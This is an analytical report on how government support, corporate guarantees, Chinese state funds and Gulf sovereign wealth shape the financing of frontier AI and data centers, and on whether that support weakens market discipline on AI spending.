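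In August 2025 the government agreed to buy just under 10% of Intel, the largest American-owned maker of processors, for $8.9 billion. Intel had lost almost $19 billion the year before. The money came from grants that the Biden administration had already awarded under a 2022 law to bring chip production back to the United States, so the government got shares for money it had planned to give away. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

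Intel does not train frontier models, and the purchase did not directly help the companies that do. But it may have changed expectations of a rescue, which are central to Kornai's theory. Investors had now seen the government become a part-owner of a struggling technology company that it considered strategic.

The Energy Department lends to utilities and power companies. It closed a loan to AEP Texas in July 2026, according to its page *Learn more about Loans*, which also lists loans to restart closed reactors in Pennsylvania and at Palisades in Michigan. Patteson (2026) reported in *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid* that the Texas loan should finance roughly 100 transmission projects, and the demand behind them comes largely from data centers. The department presented the loan as a way to lower electricity bills. A regulated utility can usually borrow from private lenders,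 so the loan probably did more to lower AEP Texas's interest rate than to fund power lines that nobody else would have financed.

The nuclear program is larger and riskier. The department offered up to $17.5 billion in loans to speed up ten large reactors at five sites (McDermott and Daly, 2026, *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans*). The loans pay for components that take a long time to make and leave construction to other lenders. Utilities and the reactor's designer, Westinghouse, would add up to $5 billion in equity. If that equity absorbs the first losses, as equity normally does, taxpayers start to lose money once losses exceed about 22% of the combined loans and equity.

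Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the risk to taxpayers "very, very low". But the only two large reactors the United States has built from scratch in recent decades, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, opened years late and billions of dollars over budget. Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants companies to build power plants "that pass the market test" and expects the next administration to use the same powers to favor other kinds of energy.

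These loans may well pay for reactors that private investors would have refused to fund, but the reactors would start producing power in the mid-2030s, too late to influence the next few generations of AI. Together with the Texas loan, the reactor loans total less than $21 billion, under 3% of what four hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026 alone.

### Easier bonds and faster permits

In August 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, signaled that it was in effect exempting certain data center debt from key securitization rules, according to *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026). Securitization means bundling debts or rents and selling investors bonds that are paid from the bundle. Under rules that date mostly from after the 2008 financial crisis, the firm that assembles a bundle must generally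 keep 5% of the risk and tell buyers what the bundle contains. On $2 billion of bonds, the firm would have $100 million of its own money at risk.

An exemption from either duty weakens market discipline directly. Buyers would know less about the debt, or the seller would care less about its quality, and more money would reach data centers. Borrowers with weak credit stand to gain most, because hyperscalers can sell ordinary bonds on the strength of their own profits. The SEC's relief is therefore more relevant to frontier scaling than its zero cost to taxpayers would suggest.

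The permitting law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), is much better known. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House followed 249 to 176 on December 1. President Trump signed it on December 3, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

The act shortens environmental reviews, sets faster timelines for power lines, pipelines, solar farms and other projects, and makes it harder for a new administration to withdraw permits. It also cuts the time opponents have to sue over an energy project from five years to 150 days (Inquisitr, *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects*, 2026). Little of the text concerns data centers, but Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls it "very much a data center bill"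 because a lack of power is the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure.

Supporters argue that the law makes the industry pay more. It directs federal regulators to require large data centers to cover the cost of their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cites an estimate from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, that data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over a decade, roughly $35 billion more than under the old policy.

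That would be a real gain for other electricity customers, but it would hardly discourage building, because the extra $3.5 billion a year is about half a percent of the four hyperscalers' planned spending for 2026. Delay is more expensive, since leaving $100 billion of chips and buildings idle for a year for lack of a power line would cost $8 billion in interest alone at a rate of 8%.

Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejects both environmental groups' view that BAAJA is a gift to data centers and some supporters' claim that it would not help them at all. The bill deals mainly with federal reviews and permits, so it does more for a developer waiting for a transmission line than for one facing a hostile town council. Local opposition is growing. Heatmap's polling found that 71% of Americans oppose having a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier.

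The administration claims that the permitting law will unlock $1.5 trillion of energy investment, but its actual effect is uncertain. Portuondo (2026), in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, expects a dispute over where the money goes, because the Democrats who helped write the law want renewable power and Trump prefers other sources.

Local opposition and power shortages had stopped far more construction in 2026 than investors had, so BAAJA loosens a brake on AI other than market discipline.

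### The Ohio campus

*OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site* (Shillcock, 2026) reports that the Energy Department has joined SB Energy, Nvidia and OpenAI in a construction project on and around the site of the department's former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, southern Ohio. The work should take six years. SB Energy, which belongs to Japan's SoftBank, will build, own and run the data centers, and OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) puts the planned capacity at roughly 8 gigawatts, enough to power as many as six million homes, with the first tenth due by 2028.

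The campus's electricity depends on a 2025 trade deal in which Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. The US government chooses the projects and controls the vehicles that hold them, while Japanese state lenders provide most of the money. In February 2026 the US government chose one of the first projects, a gas power complex at the Ohio site costing about $33 billion, with SB Energy as operator. At least 92% of the campus's new power will come from natural gas, according to Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026). The two governments split the income equally until Japan has recovered its investment, after which the United States receives 90%. If the plant loses money, Japanese public lenders bear most of the loss and American taxpayers very little.

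OpenAI had a harder time financing the buildings because it has no investment-grade credit rating, which rating agencies give to borrowers they consider reliable. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* that in July 2026 OpenAI was negotiating for Nvidia to guarantee about $250 billion of lease and construction debt, so that lenders could rely on Nvidia's credit instead. With chips included, the total could exceed $500 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026).

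The deal that Nvidia signed on August 17 was much smaller. It covers the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option on the rest, and caps Nvidia's payments at $105 billion. In return Nvidia becomes the only chip supplier for that part of the campus, and it is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, describes how the guarantee works:

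1. OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent.
2. SB Energy looks for another tenant at the same price.
3. If it finds none, it tries to sell the site.
4. Nvidia pays whatever shortfall remains, up to the cap.
5. OpenAI owes Nvidia the money that Nvidia has paid.

If Nvidia had guaranteed a value of $10 billion for one building and SB Energy could sell it for only $7 billion, Nvidia would pay the $3 billion difference. OpenAI would have a duty to repay Nvidia, but that duty would be worth little because OpenAI would already have failed to pay its rent. The failure of the best-known AI developer would probably also reduce demand for data centers everywhere, lowering both the building's sale price and Nvidia's own sales. The maximum payment is less than two quarters of Nvidia's recent profits, but it would come due when those profits were shrinking.

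Dina stresses that Nvidia backs the buildings but not OpenAI's rent. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* makes this distinction less clear, describing support for "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as for the value of the site. Either way, the guarantee takes effect in stages as data centers open between 2028 and 2030. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, added in November that it applies only once financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Lenders must therefore commit first, but this is a weaker check than it sounds because they know the guarantee will follow.

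Kress herself reportedly pushed the figure down from $250 billion to $105 billion. If so, a cautious executive at a supplier imposed more discipline on OpenAI's largest project than any outside investor had. Nvidia still has a strong reason to keep the project going, because it expects OpenAI's plans, including a full build-out in Ohio, to bring in about $600 billion of orders by 2030.

Local taxpayers also contribute. Under terms that Pike County (2026) proposed in November, each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. SB Energy would instead pay the county, schools and other local bodies $120 million by September 2029 and then about $5.4 million a year for each building in operation, or a total of $1.5 billion if it builds 17. At a tax rate of 1%, the tax on any building worth more than about $541 million would exceed that annual payment. Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee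 on about half of the campus suggests that each building will be worth many times $541 million. But without an exemption, the developer might have gone elsewhere, and the rural county would have received nothing.

The Ohio campus fits the soft-budget theory well, except that the main guarantor is Nvidia, a private company. Without its guarantee, lenders would probably have asked OpenAI for much higher interest or refused to lend. The public contribution is mostly land and power. There would have been little to finance without them, but they don't protect lenders if OpenAI cannot pay.

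### From a backstop to a public stake

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal backstop. David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that others would take the place of any that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also rejected the idea of a backstop.

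Within weeks, according to the Open Markets Institute, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that "A reversal would risk recession. We can't afford to go backwards." This is compatible with his earlier statement, because a government can let one developer fail and still try to keep the industry's spending from falling. In that case, lenders to OpenAI should expect no help, while those who finance chips and data centers for the whole industry may expect some.

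The distinction may not hold in practice if, as Leicht suspects, OpenAI's failure would bring others down with it. He thinks OpenAI seems indispensable partly because it has made many deals with other companies and foreign governments, all of which would have a reason to lobby for its survival. The Ohio campus has since tied Nvidia and SoftBank more closely to OpenAI and made the Energy Department a partner.

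A federal stake in OpenAI would tie the government to the company even more closely. By June 2026 the administration was reportedly in talks about taking one (Chen, 2026, *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*). By July OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), which linked the idea to scrutiny in Washington over the misuse of advanced models and over who would share in the industry's wealth. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early. Altman has argued that a financial stake is the best way to let the public share in the gains from AI. The two sides had not reached an agreement when these reports were published.

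At the $840 billion valuation that the Open Markets Institute gives for early 2026, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $42 billion. A gift of shares is the reverse of a subsidy, since the company receives no cash and the public gains if it prospers. But the government's stake would be about twice what it has offered in loans for reactors and the Texas grid, and an official who let OpenAI fail would wipe out a public asset.

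Lenders would take this into account. In the earlier example, a company with a 10% chance of default had to pay 15.6% interest when nobody expected a rescue. If a public stake led lenders to put the chance of a full rescue at 20%, they would accept about 13%. On $100 billion of debt, the company would save $2.5 billion a year without any government payment. Whether public ownership would also make the government a more lenient or a stricter overseer is a separate question.

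### Is it a bailout?

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer think a bailout has already begun. They consider BAAJA a covert bailout that helps put AI development beyond the reach of market discipline, and they group it with the SEC's relief, government contracts and a White House request that federal agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. Scherer also wrote the Open Markets Institute's report, so the two texts are not independent interpretations.

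BAAJA fits the label poorly. Block reserved the term for help to enterprises in financial distress. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the bill in September, before the November sell-offs, and versions of permitting reform had stalled in Congress for decades. Renewable energy companies wanted this one at least as much as AI companies did, and 46 House Democrats voted for it. Most of these supporters would still have backed it if every AI developer had been highly profitable.

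The SEC's relief comes closer, because it makes risky AI debt easier to sell, and some borrowers were running out of willing lenders. The request on liability matters most for safety. The White House made it on November 12, a week after the first sell-off, and presented it as an update to old rules. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to hide a security breach, so limiting liability might bring more incidents to light. It would also remove one of the few financial reasons developers have to prevent them, and this would be true even if investors cut their spending.

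Scherer's report finds that governments usually justify bailouts by arguing that the company is too important to lose and that it does not deserve its fate. Sacks's remark about a recession supports the first argument for an open rescue. The November sell-offs could support the second, since the industry could blame its troubles on high interest rates, an election and a scandal at Nvidia instead of its own spending.

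Leicht expects such pleas to fail, partly because AI is so unpopular that a rescue could ruin the politicians behind it. The midterm elections, held after he wrote, strengthened his case. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 after a campaign in which voters turned against data centers. A direct bailout on the scale of 2008 would need their votes, but loans under existing programs, exemptions from bond rules and instructions to federal agencies would not. If the industry runs into serious trouble before 2029, help is more likely to come in these less visible forms, as Block predicted it would if Congress ever blocked open support.

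## China: state funds, cheap power and idle data centers

The United States would probably have to rescue AI companies quietly, but China's central and local governments support AI openly, through investment funds, cheap electricity and state-owned companies that build data centers. They have announced very large sums, but the funds have paid out much less so far, mostly to data centers and the chip industry. The companies that train China's best models rely mainly on private money, and by late 2026 they lacked chips more than cash.

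### Announced money and spent money

| Program | Announced size | Known progress | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third national chip fund | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | 160 billion yuan launched by January 2025 | Makers of chips and chip equipment |
| National AI industry fund | 60 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan for DeepSeek, among other deals | AI companies |
| National venture guidance fund | 1 trillion yuan | 100 billion yuan pledged by the central government | Mostly very young companies |
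| Shanghai's industry funds, January 2026 batch | 22.9 billion yuan, including partners' money | 4.7 billion yuan planned from the city's funds | 17 smaller funds, six of them for AI |
| Shenzhen's compute vouchers | Up to 500 million yuan a year | Depends on claims | Companies that rent compute |
| East Data, West Computing | No fixed total | More than 43.5 billion yuan of direct investment by mid-2024 | Inland data centers |
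| National AI data center network | About $295 billion over five years | Still a draft in June 2026 | Data centers using mostly Chinese technology |

The chip fund, known as the Big Fund, has spent much less than its total capital. TechNode's *China's Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024) lists 19 shareholders, led by the finance ministry with 17.4%. Taipei Times (2024) describes the ministry's 60 billion yuan as paid-in capital. But 60 billion is also 17.4% of the fund's total 344 billion yuan, so it is more likely the amount the ministry has promised to pay over several years.

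Li's *China's Big Fund Phase 3* reported that the fund began work with 160 billion yuan, which went to two subsidiary funds, one for chip packaging and one for equipment and materials. TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) found that by August 2026 the packaging fund had disclosed only two investments, one of them worth 300 million yuan. The equipment fund had been the most active part of the Big Fund's third phase, and one of its flagship deals was worth 450 million yuan. Together, these two deals are worth less than half a percent of the 160 billion. The real total is higher because the fund does not publish the price of every deal, but the fund is investing slowly.

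The programs also overlap. Nearly all of the national AI fund's 60 billion yuan comes from the chip fund, so adding the two counts the same money twice. The venture guidance fund expects local governments and private investors to supply most of its trillion yuan. It mainly backs companies worth less than 500 million yuan, which rules out every Chinese frontier developer.

Shanghai's funds work similarly on a smaller scale. The city buys a minority share in professionally managed funds, and other investors supply the rest. City money makes up about a fifth of the total in the batch described in the Shanghai government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). This arrangement keeps some market discipline if the other investors are private, but much less if they are state bodies from elsewhere.

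### Vouchers and cheap electricity

A compute voucher is a coupon that a city gives to a company to cover part of its bill at a data center. Shenzhen's vouchers pay up to half of the cost of renting compute to train a model, or 60% for a startup, up to a limit of 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) per recipient. An Nvidia B300 chip rented for $7.19 an hour in November 2026, according to the Liquid Compute index, so the maximum subsidy would pay for about 24 of them for a year. That could keep a small startup in business but would make little difference to a frontier developer.

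The electricity discounts are more generous. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. These chips need 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, to do the same work. With the full discount, a data center using Chinese chips would therefore pay 65% to 75% as much for electricity as one using H20s at the normal price for the same work.

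Power is a small part of the cost of advanced compute. If a B300 draws two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, and electricity costs eight cents per kilowatt-hour, the chip uses 16 cents of power an hour. That is about 2% of its rental price, so halving the price of electricity would save about 1%.

Getting connected to the grid quickly is worth far more. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that Chinese builders routinely finish 100-megawatt data centers in under a year, with few power shortages or public protests to delay them. China's state grid companies plan to invest more than 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion) between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years. Most of that investment serves homes and factories, but it also spares AI companies the wait for power that has delayed many American projects.

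The East Data, West Computing program, which began in 2022, steers data centers from crowded coastal cities to inland provinces with cheap land and electricity. The distance slightly delays responses to users, which matters for payments and online games but not for training a model, so the inland sites are better suited to frontier scaling than to many other uses.

### Whose money the developers use

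DeepSeek, the company whose cheap model frightened investors in January 2025, took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that people had expected the Big Fund to lead the round. Instead the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan of his own. The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest outside investors.

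The national AI fund invested 1 billion yuan in DeepSeek's first funding round. According to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), this bought about 0.28% of the company, which implies a valuation of roughly 357 billion yuan. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reports almost the same value, 351 billion yuan, based on a luggage maker's stock exchange filing.

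A second round followed in October. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that DeepSeek first aimed for 50 billion yuan, raised the target to about 100 billion because so many investors wanted to take part, and ended with about 105.5 billion. The new investors' platform holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, which is valued at 615.5 billion yuan, so the value of the stake roughly matches the amount raised.

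State money played a larger part this time. China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company, supplied 8 billion yuan, or about 7.7% of the round, eight times what the national AI fund had paid in June. An entity under the state-controlled broker Citic Securities invested the same amount, and China Telecom invested less. Across both rounds, identifiable state money makes up 6% of the total without Citic and 11% with it. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* counts some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors, so the true share may be higher. But the round raised twice its original target, so DeepSeek could surely have replaced the state money with private money.

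| Developer | Value | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $92 billion (November 2026) | Founder, Tencent, CATL and other companies; some state money |
| Zhipu, also called Z.AI | $95 billion (June 2026) | Private investors, city funds, Hong Kong listing |
| Moonshot | $30 billion (June 2026) | Private investors, including Alibaba and Tencent |
| MiniMax | $18 billion (June 2026) | Private investors, Hong Kong listing |
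| Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu | Long-established listed companies | Their own businesses and borrowing |

Zhipu has taken more local government money than its rivals. In March 2025 it received about 1.8 billion yuan from state funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. In January 2026 it raised about $560 million by listing its shares in Hong Kong, and MiniMax raised about $620 million there a day later. Both had already published heavy losses. In the first half of 2025 Zhipu lost about 1.75 billion yuan on an adjusted basis, or nine yuan for every yuan of revenue. MiniMax lost about $3.50 per dollar of revenue in the first nine months of that year, more than three times OpenAI's ratio in the third quarter of 2026.

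The Chinese losses were small in absolute terms. OpenAI now loses in about two days what Zhipu lost in those six months. Still, public investors bought shares in companies with worse ratios than OpenAI's, so the state had little market discipline to remove.

DeepSeek's shareholders have hardly any means of imposing market discipline if its losses grow. According to 金融界, investors in the June round receive a share of any profits but no votes or board seats, and they cannot sell for five years. The only exception is the national AI fund, which has votes and may sell when it likes. Its 0.28% stake is too small to outvote anyone, though a founder in China has other reasons to listen to a government shareholder. Liang told investors that DeepSeek wanted only to make its models more intelligent.

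### Idle data centers and Beijing's own brake

Soft budgets are much easier to find in construction. After ChatGPT appeared, local governments and inexperienced investors rushed to build AI data centers. By early 2025, Chinese media reported that as much as 80% of the newly built capacity stood unused, and that July Reuters reported utilization of only 20% to 30%. At 25% utilization, each hour of useful work has to cover four hours of a chip's depreciation. A private owner who faced those costs would stop building, but local officials had other reasons to continue, such as reporting investment figures and attracting an industry. Guizhou, which has heavy debts, hosts some of the country's largest data centers, according to TechRadar's *China is quietly building a data center empire in its poorest provinces*.

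High vacancy does not mean that China has too much compute for AI. Everlyn and colleagues find an oversupply of space alongside a shortage of AI capacity, because the industry grew up serving many small customers and its older buildings were not designed for large AI clusters. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) quotes Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai computing company, who said that surplus and shortage "exist at the same time". He blamed three mismatches:

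- Training needs large clusters of chips, whereas answering users' questions can run on small groups.
- Capacity is tight at peak hours and idle at night, and prices do not vary enough to move work between them.
- Places with cheap power have few customers, and places with customers have little power.

Xie Rendong of Tencent Financial Cloud said demand for compute was growing three times as fast as supply. His employer sells compute, so he has an interest in saying so, but ByteDance, which owns TikTok, already rents about a fifth of China's data center capacity.

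Beijing responded to the waste in 2025. In July, President Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. The central government barred local governments from taking part in small data center projects and required new projects in the west to show power contracts and a plausible rate of use. Reuters counted more than 100 canceled projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. Officials also began planning a national network for selling spare capacity to distant customers.

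China is therefore the clearest case of a state that first removes market discipline and then imposes its own. Investors refuse to fund a project of any size if they expect it to lose money, while Beijing's rules discourage small, scattered projects and favor large ones in approved places. Frontier developers need large clusters, so rules against waste may help frontier scaling even as they lead to canceled data centers. None of these curbs concerns the safety of AI models.

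They have not reduced total construction either. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) described a nationwide scramble for data centers in July 2026, with towns and counties winning projects from major cities despite worries about overbuilding. *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition* (Wu, 2026) found that expansion was speeding up in November. Everlyn and colleagues put China's capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, with another 20 scheduled to open, compared with 56 gigawatts of existing capacity in the United States. State telecom companies own a third of China's existing capacity.

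The central government's newest conditions concern energy and technology. DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026) reports that operators must plan new data centers together with renewable power projects. Constantin's *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (2026) reports that the draft national network would use 80% Chinese technology. If the government builds the network in full, it will spend about $59 billion a year, 8% of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

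### The American rule on rented chips

The best chips for training come from Nvidia, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Chinese developers got around this by renting computing time abroad. A data center in Malaysia could legally buy Nvidia chips and sell time on them to a customer in Beijing. American rules already required a license to send such chips to a company based in China, even at a foreign site, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains, but Chinese developers could still rent from a foreign owner.

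A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets these rentals. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives its purpose as stopping companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

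1. A seller needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo.
2. Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The limit applies to a single data center or to several linked ones.
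3. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or risk losing access to future chips.
4. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license too, unless the buyer is American.

The threshold of 12 million units is only about 760 advanced chips, based on an earlier White House estimate that equated 26.9 million units with about 1,700 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* quotes that estimate. With cooling, 760 chips would draw roughly one megawatt, while Chinese internet companies lease about two gigawatts of data centers abroad and had been on course to double that by 2029. A developer could spread its customers' questions over many small, separate sites, but training a frontier model takes thousands of closely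 connected chips.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is especially exposed to US chip curbs because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). This is a worst-case forecast, since some licenses may still come through. No frontier developer reported a delay that long after investors sold AI stocks in the same month.

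Zhipu's trouble began before the chip rule. It had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November and missed the date. OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder to copy by *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and one source partly blamed this for the delay. The chip rule could now push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Zhipu was worth $95 billion in June and could have sold more shares, so a shortage of money is very unlikely to have caused the delay.

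More funding would not solve this kind of shortage. It would mostly raise prices, as with the land in Krugman's example. The United States has allowed some chip sales to China under license since January 2026, but it limits shipments of each product to half of what American customers receive (Federal Register, 2026). Beijing's target of 80% Chinese technology would reduce those sales further.

The rule may also help American developers. Asian data centers have been looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times, and the price of renting a B300 fell 7% within weeks of the end of October. Other developers will probably train their models on the chips that Moonshot can no longer use. In the simplest race models, a wider gap lets the leader be more careful, so the rule could still reduce risk if American developers do not use the cheaper compute to race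 one another.

### An unlimited budget or a lean competitor

Judging by official announcements, China's AI budget has few limits. The state has committed trillions of yuan to chips, power lines and data centers. State companies own half-empty data centers that they have no urgent reason to close, and the government could support a failing developer without needing a vote in a hostile parliament. Even the private giants are spending more cash than they bring in. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent $20 billion on capital projects in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the figure of a year earlier, and all three had negative free cash flow for the first time on record.

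The developers' own accounts support the opposite view. That $20 billion is about a tenth of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent in the following quarter, though that figure excludes ByteDance, China's biggest spender. DeepSeek's two record funding rounds raised a total of about $23 billion, only slightly more than OpenAI lost in six months. Scarcity has also forced Chinese developers to economize. GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released on November 23, has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and its new design lets it match models roughly three to four times its size.

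However, part of this thrift depends on distillation, which lets a developer learn from a model that somebody else paid to train. If investors forced OpenAI to cut back, Chinese developers would have fewer strong models to learn from, so market discipline on American companies would slow them too.

The evidence favors the lean view for AI developers and the soft budget view for data centers. The state has paid for projects that private investors would have refused, but many of these were data centers that sat idle and so did nothing to make models more capable. At the frontier, private investors offered DeepSeek more money than it first asked for, and chips still ran short. State money could speed up frontier scaling most by producing Chinese chips good enough to replace Nvidia's. The Big Fund's third phase now invests in companies that design AI processors and the switches that connect them,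 and the draft data center plan would guarantee these companies a buyer. A private investor might hesitate to fund a chip that is worse than Nvidia's, but with foreign chips blocked by both China and governments abroad, Chinese data centers would have little else to buy.

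## The Gulf: sovereign wealth funds as investors and hosts

China's government mostly supports Chinese companies, but the oil and gas monarchies of the Persian Gulf have no frontier AI developer, so they buy shares in American ones and offer them land, power and money for data centers. If this money had no limit, it could keep a loss-making developer going after private investors had left, at no cost to American taxpayers.

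Gulf sovereign wealth funds manage roughly $4 trillion to $6 trillion, according to Patterson's *Disappearing Gulf Capital*. They want a return, but they also want to make their countries less dependent on energy, which has supplied between half and nearly 90% of government revenue. Saudi Arabia wants AI to produce 12% of its economic output by 2030, and the United Arab Emirates is aiming for 40% by 2031 (Hancock, *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*, 2026). The Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* adds that these states want to develop and use advanced technology themselves, partly for their armed forces. An investor with these aims may accept a lower return than a pension fund would and ask for things a pension fund would not want.

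### The funds and their stakes

| Vehicle | Country | Who controls it | Role in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mubadala | UAE | Government of Abu Dhabi | Invests widely and backs G42 |
| MGX | UAE | Founded in 2024 by Mubadala and G42 | Buys shares in AI developers and data centers |
| G42 | UAE | Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan | Builds and runs data centers |
| Public Investment Fund (PIF) | Saudi Arabia | Saudi state | Owns 51% of Humain |
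| Humain | Saudi Arabia | PIF, with the oil company Aramco | Builds data centers and invests in developers |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Qatar | Qatari state | Buys shares in AI developers |

Sheikh Tahnoun, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs MGX, an investor in OpenAI. He also oversees the company that is building a data center for OpenAI.

The funds have bought into all three of the best-known young American developers.

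| Investment | Date | Gulf investors | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | December 2024 | QIA, Oman Investment Authority, Kingdom Holding | Part of $6 billion |
| Stargate, OpenAI's US data center program | 2025 | MGX | Part of a planned $500 billion |
| OpenAI | 2025 | MGX | Not public |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | QIA | Part of $13 billion |
| xAI | Early 2026 | Humain, MGX, QIA | Humain $3 billion of $20 billion |
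| Anthropic | May 2026 | MGX | Part of $65 billion |

Humain's shares in xAI became shares in SpaceX when xAI and SpaceX merged, and SpaceX then went public. If Humain loses confidence in the developer, it can now sell its stake much more easily than it could have when xAI was private.

These sums are small beside the whole industry's spending. *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026) reports that the consultancy Global SWF expects Gulf funds to invest $136 billion in 2026, and nearly half of their investment has gone to the United States. At that share, they would invest at most $68 billion there, in everything from property to software, which is less than a tenth of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend.

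Gulf sovereign wealth funds' AI investments are large compared with a single developer's losses. Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI* puts 2025 investment in AI and digital technology at $12.9 billion for Mubadala, $6 billion for Kuwait's fund and $4 billion for QIA. Together, these investments would cover about six months of OpenAI's losses at the late-2026 rate. The Gulf funds could therefore keep OpenAI operating for a while, though they could not replace the hyperscalers.

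### Whether the money changed anything

xAI's round of early 2026 is the best case for checking whether Gulf money paid for something that private investors would have refused, because Humain's share is public and xAI was losing a lot of money. Bloomberg had reported in 2025 that the company was burning about $1 billion a month, so Humain's $3 billion would have lasted about three months at that rate.

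xAI had set out to raise $15 billion and raised $20 billion. Without Humain it would still have had $17 billion, so Humain alone did not decide the round. But MGX and QIA also took part, and they have not published their shares. If they put in more than $2 billion between them, xAI would have missed its target without the Gulf. It might then have found other buyers at a lower price, as companies in that position often do.

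The best evidence that Gulf money matters is Anthropic's decision to seek it despite its reservations. In 2024, the company ruled out Saudi buyers for a block of its shares on national security grounds. In July 2025, *Wired* published an internal message in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that Anthropic would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. He disliked enriching authoritarian rulers, but thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

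Amodei wanted the Gulf funds to have a purely financial interest in Anthropic and no control over it. He still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf because he thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments part of the AI supply chain. He also saw that the prospect of money in later rounds would give the funds some soft power over the company. He proposed that Anthropic take what it could get without concessions and hold firm if the funds asked for more.

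A chief executive defending an unpopular decision has reason to exaggerate how necessary it was. By late 2026 Anthropic was also close to breaking even and had no trouble selling shares to the public. Gulf money may well have sped up its growth in 2025 without being essential to it a year later.

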